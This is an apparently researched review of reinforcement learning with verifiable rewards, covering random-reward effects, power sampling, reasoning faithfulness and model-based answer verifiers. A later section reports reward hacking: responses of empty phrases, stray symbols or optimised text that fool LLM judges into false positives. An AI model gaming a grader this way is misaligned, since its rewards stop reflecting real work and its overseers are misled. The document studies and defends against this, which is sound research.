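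The synthetic experiments are better evidence, because the researchers know which combinations were missing from training. But the tasks are far simpler than research mathematics, and the skills fit together in obvious ways. For real problems, choosing which skills to combine may be the hard part. *Primitives and Paths* reports that Qin and colleagues (2025) split mathematical problem-solving into planning, execution and verification. They found that reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they could already plan. On less familiar problems, weak planning limited the models, and the researchers called this limit a "coverage wall".

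Whether training can widen what a model can solve depends partly on what counts as a new ability. The composition experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to complete a sequence of known steps that it had practically no chance of completing before. None of these studies shows reinforcement learning producing a technique when the base model has none of its components.

### Solved open problems

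The most impressive results come from systems that nobody can test in this way. Models from 2026 have solved open mathematical problems, including some from Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set. If a solution really was missing from the literature, the model can't have memorised it from its training text, which is a stronger guarantee than any exam gives.

It still doesn't show that reinforcement learning supplied the missing ability. The base model might find the same argument once in a million attempts, in which case training made the search practical. Or the argument might combine standard techniques in an order that the base model would almost never try, as in the experiments with $f(g(x))$. A finished system may also succeed because of better training text, worked solutions from people or other models, software tools, or a very large number of attempts.

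Testing the base model directly would be expensive. Showing with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than once in a million attempts would require about three million attempts without a success, and a reliable way to check each one. A smaller test would still be informative if both models had the same tools and number of attempts. No developer has published such a test for these problems, and outside researchers can't run one without access to the base model.

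## How much of the gain depends on rewarding correctness?

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, some methods that don't reward correct answers should also bring them out. Researchers have tested this by rewarding models at random, and by changing how they sample from the base model without further training. These methods recover much of the gain on some easier benchmarks but far less on the hardest ones. The experiments all used open-weight models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters.

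### Rewarding wrong answers and coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. They kept the problems and settings fixed between runs and changed only what earned the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
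| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers picked problems where the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded attempts that repeated it. This reward still carries some information, because a wrong answer is often close to the right one and the model has to finish its work to be rewarded. But rewarding attempts by coin toss, which carries no information, still produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

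With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on each token should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining push to clipping, GRPO's limit on large changes to a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 50% has a band from 40% to 60%. Clipping blocks upward pushes above the band and downward pushes below it. A token that starts at 85% has a band from 68% to 102%. Its probability can't exceed 100%, so clipping never blocks its upward pushes but can still block downward ones, and the probability tends to rise. Random rewards therefore make the model do more of what it was already likely to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

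For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python, which it did in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

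The habit helps only some models. The same opening sentence lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, from 41.6% to 22.2%. Random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. The two OLMo models improved significantly only with correct answers.

Even in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards seem to have had an extra benefit. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

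### Memorised questions and a low starting score

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

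Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with 5 or 10 steps. The answers were often long decimals, so the reward included partial credit for close answers. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average score eventually passed the untrained model's best-of-16 score. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding errors made performance collapse.

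The contamination is hard to dispute, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't show that it caused the whole effect. If a model had no useful but underused habit for long arithmetic, random rewards wouldn't improve its score, whether or not the test had leaked. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which memorised answers can't explain. However, it stopped writing code when they retold the questions with a different story, so it may have memorised methods tied to particular wordings.

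Later work is split in the same way. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to layers of the network that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats questions that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasises that clipping makes a model's output less varied, and uses training questions that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math hadn't seen. This doesn't address the evidence from Wu and colleagues, which concerns the test questions.

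The starting score was also too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web note by Shao's group, reports that a prompt of irrelevant placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the standard prompt, without any training. If the starting score was again 49.4%, the placeholder text raised it to about 69%, compared with 71% after training with coin-toss rewards and 78.5% after training with correct rewards. Measured from 69%, correct rewards added about 10 points and coin-toss rewards about 2.

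In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues make clipping their main explanation and say that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They now recommend that other researchers use spurious rewards as a control.

This matters for much of the research on RLVR, including several of the transfer experiments, which tested Qwen models on MATH-500. Some other tests look less affected by memorisation. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of 272 problems from Minerva and none from AIME 2025. Memorised questions are therefore unlikely to explain the crossover that Yue and colleagues found on Minerva.

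### Sampling whole solutions by their likelihood

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left out training altogether. If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, they argue, one should be able to write down the sharpened distribution and sample from it directly. Their candidate is the power distribution,

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^\alpha,$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to a whole response $y$ to problem $x$, and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha = 4$, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

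Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens the model's distribution, but one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. Start A has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single solution. Start B has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three solutions, each with an overall probability of 0.2. The table shows how often each method picks A when $\alpha = 4$, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25.

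| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Low temperature | $0.4^4$ | $0.6^4$ | 16% |
| Power distribution | $0.4^4$ | $3 \cdot 0.2^4$ | 84% |

Low temperature favours B because it is the likelier first step, whereas the power distribution favours A because it leads to the likeliest complete solution. Using the power distribution could help with reasoning if a likely first step often leads to several mediocre continuations.

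Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, since that would mean adding up every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there.
3. The algorithm accepts the new version $y'$ in place of the old version $y$ with probability
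$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\},$$
where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$.
4. After several rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

The procedure never checks whether an answer is correct, so it relies on the base model's more likely solutions being right more often. If the base model often makes a particular mistake, the procedure would make that mistake more frequent.

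Karan and Du tested power sampling on three models and compared it with GRPO training on mathematics. Power sampling came close to GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on HumanEval (programming) and AlpacaEval 2 (conversation). They also report that repeated samples stayed varied, so pass@k was well above that of the GRPO model. The lead on programming and conversation is directly relevant to transfer, because a method that draws only on the base model should not favour subjects with an answer key.

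The sampler gets a lot of extra computation in this comparison, though. With 16 blocks and 10 rewrites per block, it generates about 43 times as many tokens as the final response contains. A GRPO model with the same budget could answer dozens of times and take a majority vote. *Power-SMC* (2026) reduces the computation with a method that is 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original sampler on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

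### A less favourable test of sampling

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared power sampling with models they had trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. They limited every method to 8,192 tokens per response.

| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
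| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO. On the AIME, it gave no consistent improvement. The one clear rise was for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, and it only brought the score to about 13.3%, which the model also got by always choosing the most likely next token.

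Power sampling didn't improve variety either. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 MATH-500 problems at least once using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling. The GRPO model solved a larger share of the problems than either with a single attempt.

Part of power sampling's failure on the AIME comes from repetition. The method raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text is very predictable, so a method that favors likely text can get stuck in it. A better sampler might avoid this, but for now the claim that sampling alone can match reinforcement learning doesn't hold up on hard problems.

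### A few decisions in each response

To find where the trained model's choices matter, Zhang and colleagues also generated responses with Qwen3-4B-Base but substituted the GRPO model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. They replaced about 4% of tokens, which raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain from GRPO.

The first of these tokens was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word and then generate the rest unaided raised accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. Once the word is known, this part of the gain evidently doesn't require marking answers. The later tokens were harder to replace. Inserting the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement raised accuracy to only 14.7%, and fixed rules for adding words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit.

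Changing a few tokens can make a large difference to ability, since each one affects everything the base model writes next. The mixed responses were almost twice as long as the base model's. But the base model could evidently write most of a good solution once a model trained on correct answers had chosen a few tokens for it. Neither power sampling nor the fixed rules produced those choices.

### Looking inside the model

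If training only changes which solutions a model prefers, its internal handling of errors might stay the same. Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined this in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, using 13 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saved during RLVR. They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions to grade-school problems, for example by adding 3 to a number. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activations.

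For that kind of mistake, the probe's score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The variation was within the margin of error, and scores for two other kinds of mistake were just as flat. A similar probe could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer (0.93), but hardly better than chance at the intermediate steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not its representation of errors.

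The study is too limited to support its title. Its first checkpoint comes after 200 training steps, but in another small model most of the internal change happened within the first 50. The probe averaged 0.983 at the most informative layer, so it could hardly have shown any improvement in how the model represents errors. There was also little improvement in performance to explain. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128. The model may have learned to make fewer mistakes without getting better at noticing planted ones.

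### Answers that don't depend on the reasoning

Rewarding correct answers can also raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, already tuned to follow instructions, on 40 kinds of puzzle, and measured whether its answers depended on what it had written. They cut the reasoning off after each token $k$ and recorded $p_k$, the probability that the model then gave to its eventual answer. The causal importance of the reasoning is

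$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where $T$ is the length of the reasoning and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far $p_k$ is from its final value. If the model already gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before it starts reasoning and nothing changes afterwards, CIR is zero.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another language model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together. Reasoning can score somewhat lower just because it doesn't repeat the question, but a low score often means that the text is vague.

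During RLVR, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a copy trained to answer immediately did about as well, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, training with reasoning raised scores by about 18 points more than training without it. So the model had learned some tasks through its written reasoning and others more directly, for example with a shortcut for transforming a grid of numbers.

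Wen and colleagues' Logic Prior is the assumption that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. The assumption fails if the model's answer is fixed before it starts writing. Sound and unsound reasoning are then equally likely to end in the right answer, so the update doesn't favor sound reasoning.

The fault seems fixable. Training a model to imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before RLVR substantially raised both measures on eight of the worst tasks. Adding either measure to the reward also worked and didn't lower accuracy.

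### Which gains should carry to other subjects?

A general habit learned in training should improve scores wherever it helps, whatever the training problems were about. Habits such as finishing the response and working in steps would explain why training on puzzles improved MATH-500 scores and why chat training nearly matched RLVR on mathematics. But a model can learn such habits only once. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning gained very little from nearly any of the rewards.

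Gains that depend on knowing which answers are right should be more concentrated in the kinds of tasks whose answers were checked during training. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that models hardly improved at logic puzzles and program simulations without practice on the same kind of problem. Shortcuts like those Yu and colleagues found also fit, because a quick way to rotate a grid doesn't help answer a medical question.

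The match isn't exact, since some elicited habits are narrow. Writing Python helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B with mathematics but made other models worse at it, and a memorised answer helps with only one question. Correct rewards may also teach something general, such as when to check a step. Zhang and colleagues tested their borrowed tokens only on mathematics, so nobody knows whether borrowing a few tokens would also improve an answer about law.

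Still, the distinction helps explain why transfer looks widest for raw models on easy questions, where there are still many useful habits to learn. On harder questions, or with a model that already has those habits, more of the remaining gain depends on correct rewards. Frontier models have already had a lot of post-training, so their recent gains from RLVR are probably more concentrated in checked tasks than experiments on raw 7-billion-parameter models would suggest. This is an extrapolation, but testing part of it on small models would take little compute. If general habits explain the gains from random rewards, the model that Shao and colleagues rewarded at random should also have improved at science questions, by nearly as much as the copy rewarded for correct answers.

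## How can a model grade free-form answers against a reference?

If the later gains from RLVR are concentrated in tasks whose answers a program can check, developers could spread them by checking more kinds of answer. Many questions in science, medicine and law have a known correct answer that people can phrase in dozens of ways. A model-based verifier can compare the trained model's answer with the reference answer, or the training program can measure the probability that the trained model assigns to the reference answer. Experiments with these methods mostly train open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on questions with fairly short answers.

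### Where matching rules fail

Math-verify, a widely used matching program, uses algebra software to check whether an answer equals its reference. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) found such rule-based matching fragile when answers are more complicated than a number. Math-verify failed to match $-4in$ with $-4ni$, which differed in the order of the symbols and the typesetting of $i$. It also failed to match two equivalent infinite products because one used $n$ as its index and the other $m$, and because the reference began with the words "The generating function is".

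Units cause similar trouble. In an example from *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the rule rejected a physics answer of 4.9 N·m because the reference was 4.9 J, although a joule is a newton-metre. Answers in several parts also cause errors. The rule didn't recognise "4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t" as the line x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t.

Ma and colleagues ran math-verify on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and it accepted 22.2% of them. It did worst on lists and text, but it rejected even multiple-choice answers when a model wrote out the option instead of giving its letter.

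### General-Reasoner's verifier

Ma and colleagues replaced the rule with a small language model. They first built a set of training questions:

1. They took WebInstruct, a collection of about 5 million instructions from sites such as StackExchange, went back to the original web pages, and kept questions with a human-written answer.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out about 1 million questions with short, clearly checkable answers.
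3. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each question's subject, answer type and difficulty, and the researchers removed mathematics below university level so that it wouldn't dominate.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight solutions to each question. The researchers dropped every question that it always got wrong or always got right, which left about 230,000.

Having Gemini mark the reinforcement-learning attempts directly would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to imitate its verdicts. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and trained it on Gemini's solutions and its verdicts on whether those solutions matched the references. The verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the short answer extracted from the response, but not the reasoning that led to it. It writes its own chain of thought and ends with "true" or "false".

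One of their examples asks for the partial pressures above a mixture of ethanol and 1-propanol. The mole fraction of ethanol is 0.300, and the pure vapour pressures are 100.0 and 37.6 torr. Multiplying each pressure by the mole fraction gives $0.300 \cdot 100.0 = 30.0$ torr for ethanol and $0.700 \cdot 37.6 = 26.32$ torr for 1-propanol. The reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". The model answered in a full sentence that named each substance and gave the second pressure with an extra digit, as 26.32 torr. The rule rejected this answer, but the verifier accepted it.

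The verdict then becomes a reward. A response from which the program can't extract an answer gets −0.5, and an accepted answer gets

$$r = 1 - 0.05 \cdot \min(10,\ |\ell^* - \ell\,|),$$

where $\ell^*$ is the length of the reference and $\ell$ the length of the answer. The sentence about ethanol is so much longer than its reference that it loses the maximum of 0.5, so it earns only half the reward although it is right. The penalty pushes the model towards answers shaped like the reference. It probably also leaves less room for text that might mislead the verifier. GRPO uses these rewards in the usual way.

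### What the verifier and the broader questions added

Ma and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on these questions for 120 steps, one with the new verifier and one with math-verify. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the copy trained with the new verifier scored 60.1% and the other scored 58.1%. The copies differed by only 0.4 points on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, and on a set of mathematics tests.

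That difference is small, given that the rule rejected nearly four in five correct answers. A rule that misses correct answers but seldom accepts wrong ones still trains the model toward correct answers, and the model can learn to write in the form the rule accepts. The copy trained with the rule stopped improving on MMLU-Pro after about 60 steps while the other kept improving, so a longer run might have widened the difference.

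Another of their comparisons tests how much the subjects beyond mathematics contributed. They trained further copies on only the mathematics questions in the collection.

| Base model and test | Before training | Mathematics only | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 47.7 | 56.9 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 53.3 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 26.7 | 29.8 | 34.2 |
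| Qwen2.5-14B, SuperGPQA | 30.7 | 35.6 | 39.5 |

On MMLU-Pro, mathematics alone produced more than four-fifths of the gain from all subjects. On the harder SuperGPQA, it produced 41% of the gain for the smaller model and 56% for the larger one. Much of what mathematics gave these raw models may be the habit of finishing an answer properly. On SuperGPQA, where such habits probably help less, practice in the other subjects made more difference. (It did little for conversation, where General-Reasoner-4B scored much like a model trained on a small fraction of the questions.)

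### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Ma and colleagues tested their verifier on the 50,000 answers that Gemini had approved, and it accepted 78.7%. A verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%, so this test doesn't show how often theirs accepts wrong answers.

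In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) included wrong answers as well. They collected university-level and competition questions in four subjects, had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer them, and asked people with training in each subject to mark the answers. The table gives accuracy, then recall, for four verifiers that read the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens before deciding.

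| Verifier | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B (specialised) | 81.6 / 55.8 | 96.3 / 96.5 | 89.2 / 91.1 | 92.6 / 92.7 |
| General-Reasoner's (specialised) | 68.8 / 88.1 | 75.1 / 88.6 | 73.1 / 85.7 | 94.3 / 97.7 |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 85.4 / 80.1 | 92.6 / 95.9 | 84.3 / 92.9 | 97.0 / 98.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (general) | 72.4 / 78.7 | 79.1 / 96.5 | 72.3 / 85.7 | 96.6 / 99.4 |

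Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are precise but miss correct answers, while general models accept more answers and are less reliable. This is true of xVerify, which missed 44% of the correct answers in mathematics, and of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had high recall but an accuracy that ranged from 72% to 97% between subjects. But General-Reasoner's specialised verifier errs by accepting too much, and Qwen3-14B, a general model, had a slightly higher overall accuracy than any specialised verifier in this setting. Developers therefore can't safely choose a verifier by type. Size isn't a good guide either, since Qwen3-32B was 6 points less accurate overall than Qwen3-14B.

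The physics results are less impressive than they look, because the published percentages imply that about 88% of the physics responses were correct. A verifier that accepted every answer would therefore have been 88% accurate. The percentages also imply that biology had only about 250 questions, rather than the roughly 1,000 the paper describes.

Working backwards from the same figures suggests that General-Reasoner's verifier accepted about 36% of wrong answers across the four subjects, compared with about 12% for Qwen3-14B and 5% for xVerify-8B. These estimates treat every mistake as a wrong verdict, although some may have been unreadable outputs. The verifier's error rate is probably lower in its intended use, because Ma and colleagues trained it on short extracted answers, whereas Li and colleagues gave it whole responses and a prompt written for xVerify.

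### When the choice of verifier matters

Aggarwal and colleagues tested verifiers on answers that are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, which they call "mathematical objects". They collected 200 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched its reference, had two people mark each one, and kept the 168 on which the two agreed.

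o3 was right in 94.05% of these cases and math-verify in 5.95%. The two figures have to add up to 100%, since the test contains only disagreements, so the second one is no estimate of how often math-verify fails in ordinary use. The errors do show that rules aren't just too strict. Of 93 answers in the test that math-verify had accepted, people rejected 88.

The same test helps explain a result from Aggarwal and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets with each of three verifiers. One dataset, DeepScaleR, consists mostly of competition problems with numerical answers. The other, the Principia Collection, contains about 249,000 synthetic graduate-level problems whose answers are mathematical objects. Before this training, the model averaged 13.31 across the study's benchmarks.

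| Verifier used in training | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

For numerical answers, the choice of verifier hardly mattered. For mathematical objects, training with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the verifier more than doubled the average score. Training with General-Reasoner's verifier made the model worse, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.4%.

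Aggarwal and colleagues say that fine-tuned verifiers agreed less with people mainly because of low recall. That can't explain the case of General-Reasoner's verifier, whose recall of 93.24% was slightly higher than GPT-OSS-120B's 92.00%. The published scores imply that each verifier accepted 69 correct answers in the test, but General-Reasoner's also accepted 14 wrong ones, compared with 2 for GPT-OSS-120B. False positives are therefore the more likely cause. Missing correct answers would slow learning, but it would be unlikely to make a model get worse at solving exam problems.

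The comparison favours GPT-OSS-120B as a verifier in one way, because the same model wrote the problems and their reference answers. It answered each problem eight times, judged which of its answers were equivalent, and supplied the reference if at least five agreed. But scores also rose on exams that GPT-OSS-120B had no part in writing, so agreement with itself can't explain the whole gain.

### Does training need answers that are hard to mark?

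Developers could avoid much of this trouble by rewriting questions so that a rule can mark the answers. Multiple choice is the simplest format, but it changes the task. On mathematics and engineering questions from SuperGPQA, o3 scored 69.1% with the options and 57.2% without them. Aggarwal and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-235B solved a problem by working backwards from the options, but made false assumptions when it had to derive the answer.

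They also wrote questions on the same topics in three formats and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each format. Their own test, PrincipiaBench, requires mathematical objects as answers, while GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice and AIME requires numbers.

| Format of the training answers | PrincipiaBench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| Mathematical objects | 29.7 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
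| Numbers | 27.3 | 43.5 | 27.0 |
| Multiple choice | 25.0 | 29.3 | 17.7 |

Multiple-choice training did worst on all three tests, including the multiple-choice one, perhaps because it rewards lucky guesses.

Training on numerical answers produced 87% of the gain that training on mathematical objects did on PrincipiaBench, and a larger gain on the AIME. Aggarwal and colleagues claim that training on complex objects carries over much better than training on simple answers, but they base this on datasets that also differ in topics and sources. When the topics were the same, the advantage shrank to about 2 points on the test designed to show it. So within mathematics and physics, training on easily graded answers carried over well to answers that are hard to grade. That result doesn't extend to subjects such as law or history, where few questions have a numerical version.

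### Answers that exploit the verifier

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how a verifier will perform in training, because training changes the answers. Suppose 99% of a model's responses are genuine attempts, 30% of which are right, and the verifier grades all of these attempts correctly. The other 1% are empty phrases, which the verifier accepts 80% of the time. With this mix of responses, the verifier is wrong on less than 1% of them.

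The average reward is $0.99 \cdot 0.3 + 0.01 \cdot 0.8 = 0.305$, with a standard deviation of about 0.46. An empty phrase gets an average advantage of $(0.8 - 0.305)/0.46 \approx +1.08$, while a genuine attempt averages slightly below zero. Each update makes empty phrases more common. If nothing interrupts the process, the average reward rises from 0.305 to 0.8 as the model's real accuracy falls to zero.

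Grading errors do much less harm when they don't depend on how an answer looks. A verifier that accepts a random 80% of correct answers and a random 20% of wrong ones still rewards a correct answer four times as often as a wrong one. The errors weaken the learning signal, but the model can't get more reward from a trick than from answering correctly.

Existing verifiers can be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, describes tests with responses that contained no answer, only a stray symbol or a stock opening phrase. These responses raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Larger judges weren't reliably safer. When researchers used a judge's own output probabilities to find text that would fool it, false-positive rates rose above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.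 Those rates are an upper bound. With more realistic additions to an answer, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based and model-based verifiers in training on mathematics. Model-based verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but they were more vulnerable to reward hacking, and the training reward could rise without a matching improvement in the model. Rule-based verifiers rejected more correct answers as the model being trained got stronger.

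The paper recommends using a rule wherever it reliably accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, and otherwise combining it with a model. Typically, the model grades only the answers the rule rejects. This recovers correct answers in unusual forms and saves computation, but it doesn't by itself stop exploits, because an empty phrase that the rule rejects still goes to the model, which may accept it.

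Its other recommendation, to use discriminative verifiers, addresses exploits more directly. A discriminative verifier gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, whereas a generative one writes text first. *Checking the Checkers* found that simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative ones stayed robust. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also found discriminative verifiers more robust during reinforcement learning.

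A grader that accepts few wrong answers can also reject many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. That may be a good tradeoff for training, because a correct answer is still about 30 times as likely to earn a reward as a corrupted one, and a model can make up for missed rewards with more attempts.

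### Using the probability of the reference answer

A verifier can't be fooled if there isn't one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, propose a method called VeriFree, which still needs the reference answer but has nothing to judge. Split a response to question $x$ into its reasoning $z$ and its final answer $y$, and let $y^*$ be the reference. If only an exact match earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

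$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for every other string, so the only term left in the sum is the probability that the model would give the reference answer after writing this reasoning. Once the model has written the reasoning, the training program can append the reference answer and compute its probability in a single pass. It doesn't have to generate an answer or keep a second model in memory.

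Differentiating $J$ gives the update,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big].$$

The first term in the inner brackets makes reasoning more likely in proportion to the probability of the reference answer after that reasoning. The second term trains the model to give the reference answer after that reasoning, and is weighted by the same probability. If the reasoning wrongly ends with a total of 7 apples when the reference is 6, two earlier methods would still give the second term full weight, which would teach the model to write 6 after concluding 7. In VeriFree, 6 has a low probability after such reasoning, so the second term adds little to the update.

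VeriFree also gives a less noisy signal. With a verifier, the reward depends on two random samples, the model's reasoning and then its answer. Suppose half of the model's reasoning samples lead to the reference answer 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The verifier's reward is 1 or 0 with an average of 0.6, so its variance is $0.6 \cdot 0.4 = 0.24$. VeriFree's reward is 0.9 or 0.3, which has the same average but a variance of only 0.09. The difference of 0.15 is the noise from sampling the answer, which VeriFree removes by calculating the probability exactly. Zhou and colleagues use a standard statistical result called Rao–Blackwellisation to prove that the variance of the update is never higher than with a verifier.

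The rewards are also fractions, so even when all eight attempts in a group would have failed a pass/fail check, the model can still learn from the attempts whose reasoning came closer.

All of this assumes that only one string is correct. If the reference is 8/5, and some reasoning leads the model to write "1.6" with probability 0.6 and "8/5" with probability 0.3, a perfect verifier would give an expected reward of 0.9, but VeriFree gives 0.3. VeriFree would give a higher reward, 0.4, to worse reasoning that led to "8/5" with probability 0.4 and to wrong answers otherwise.

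### VeriFree against a verifier

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes with VeriFree and with General-Reasoner's verifier.

| Model size and test | Before training | With the verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4 billion, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 billion, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7 billion, SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
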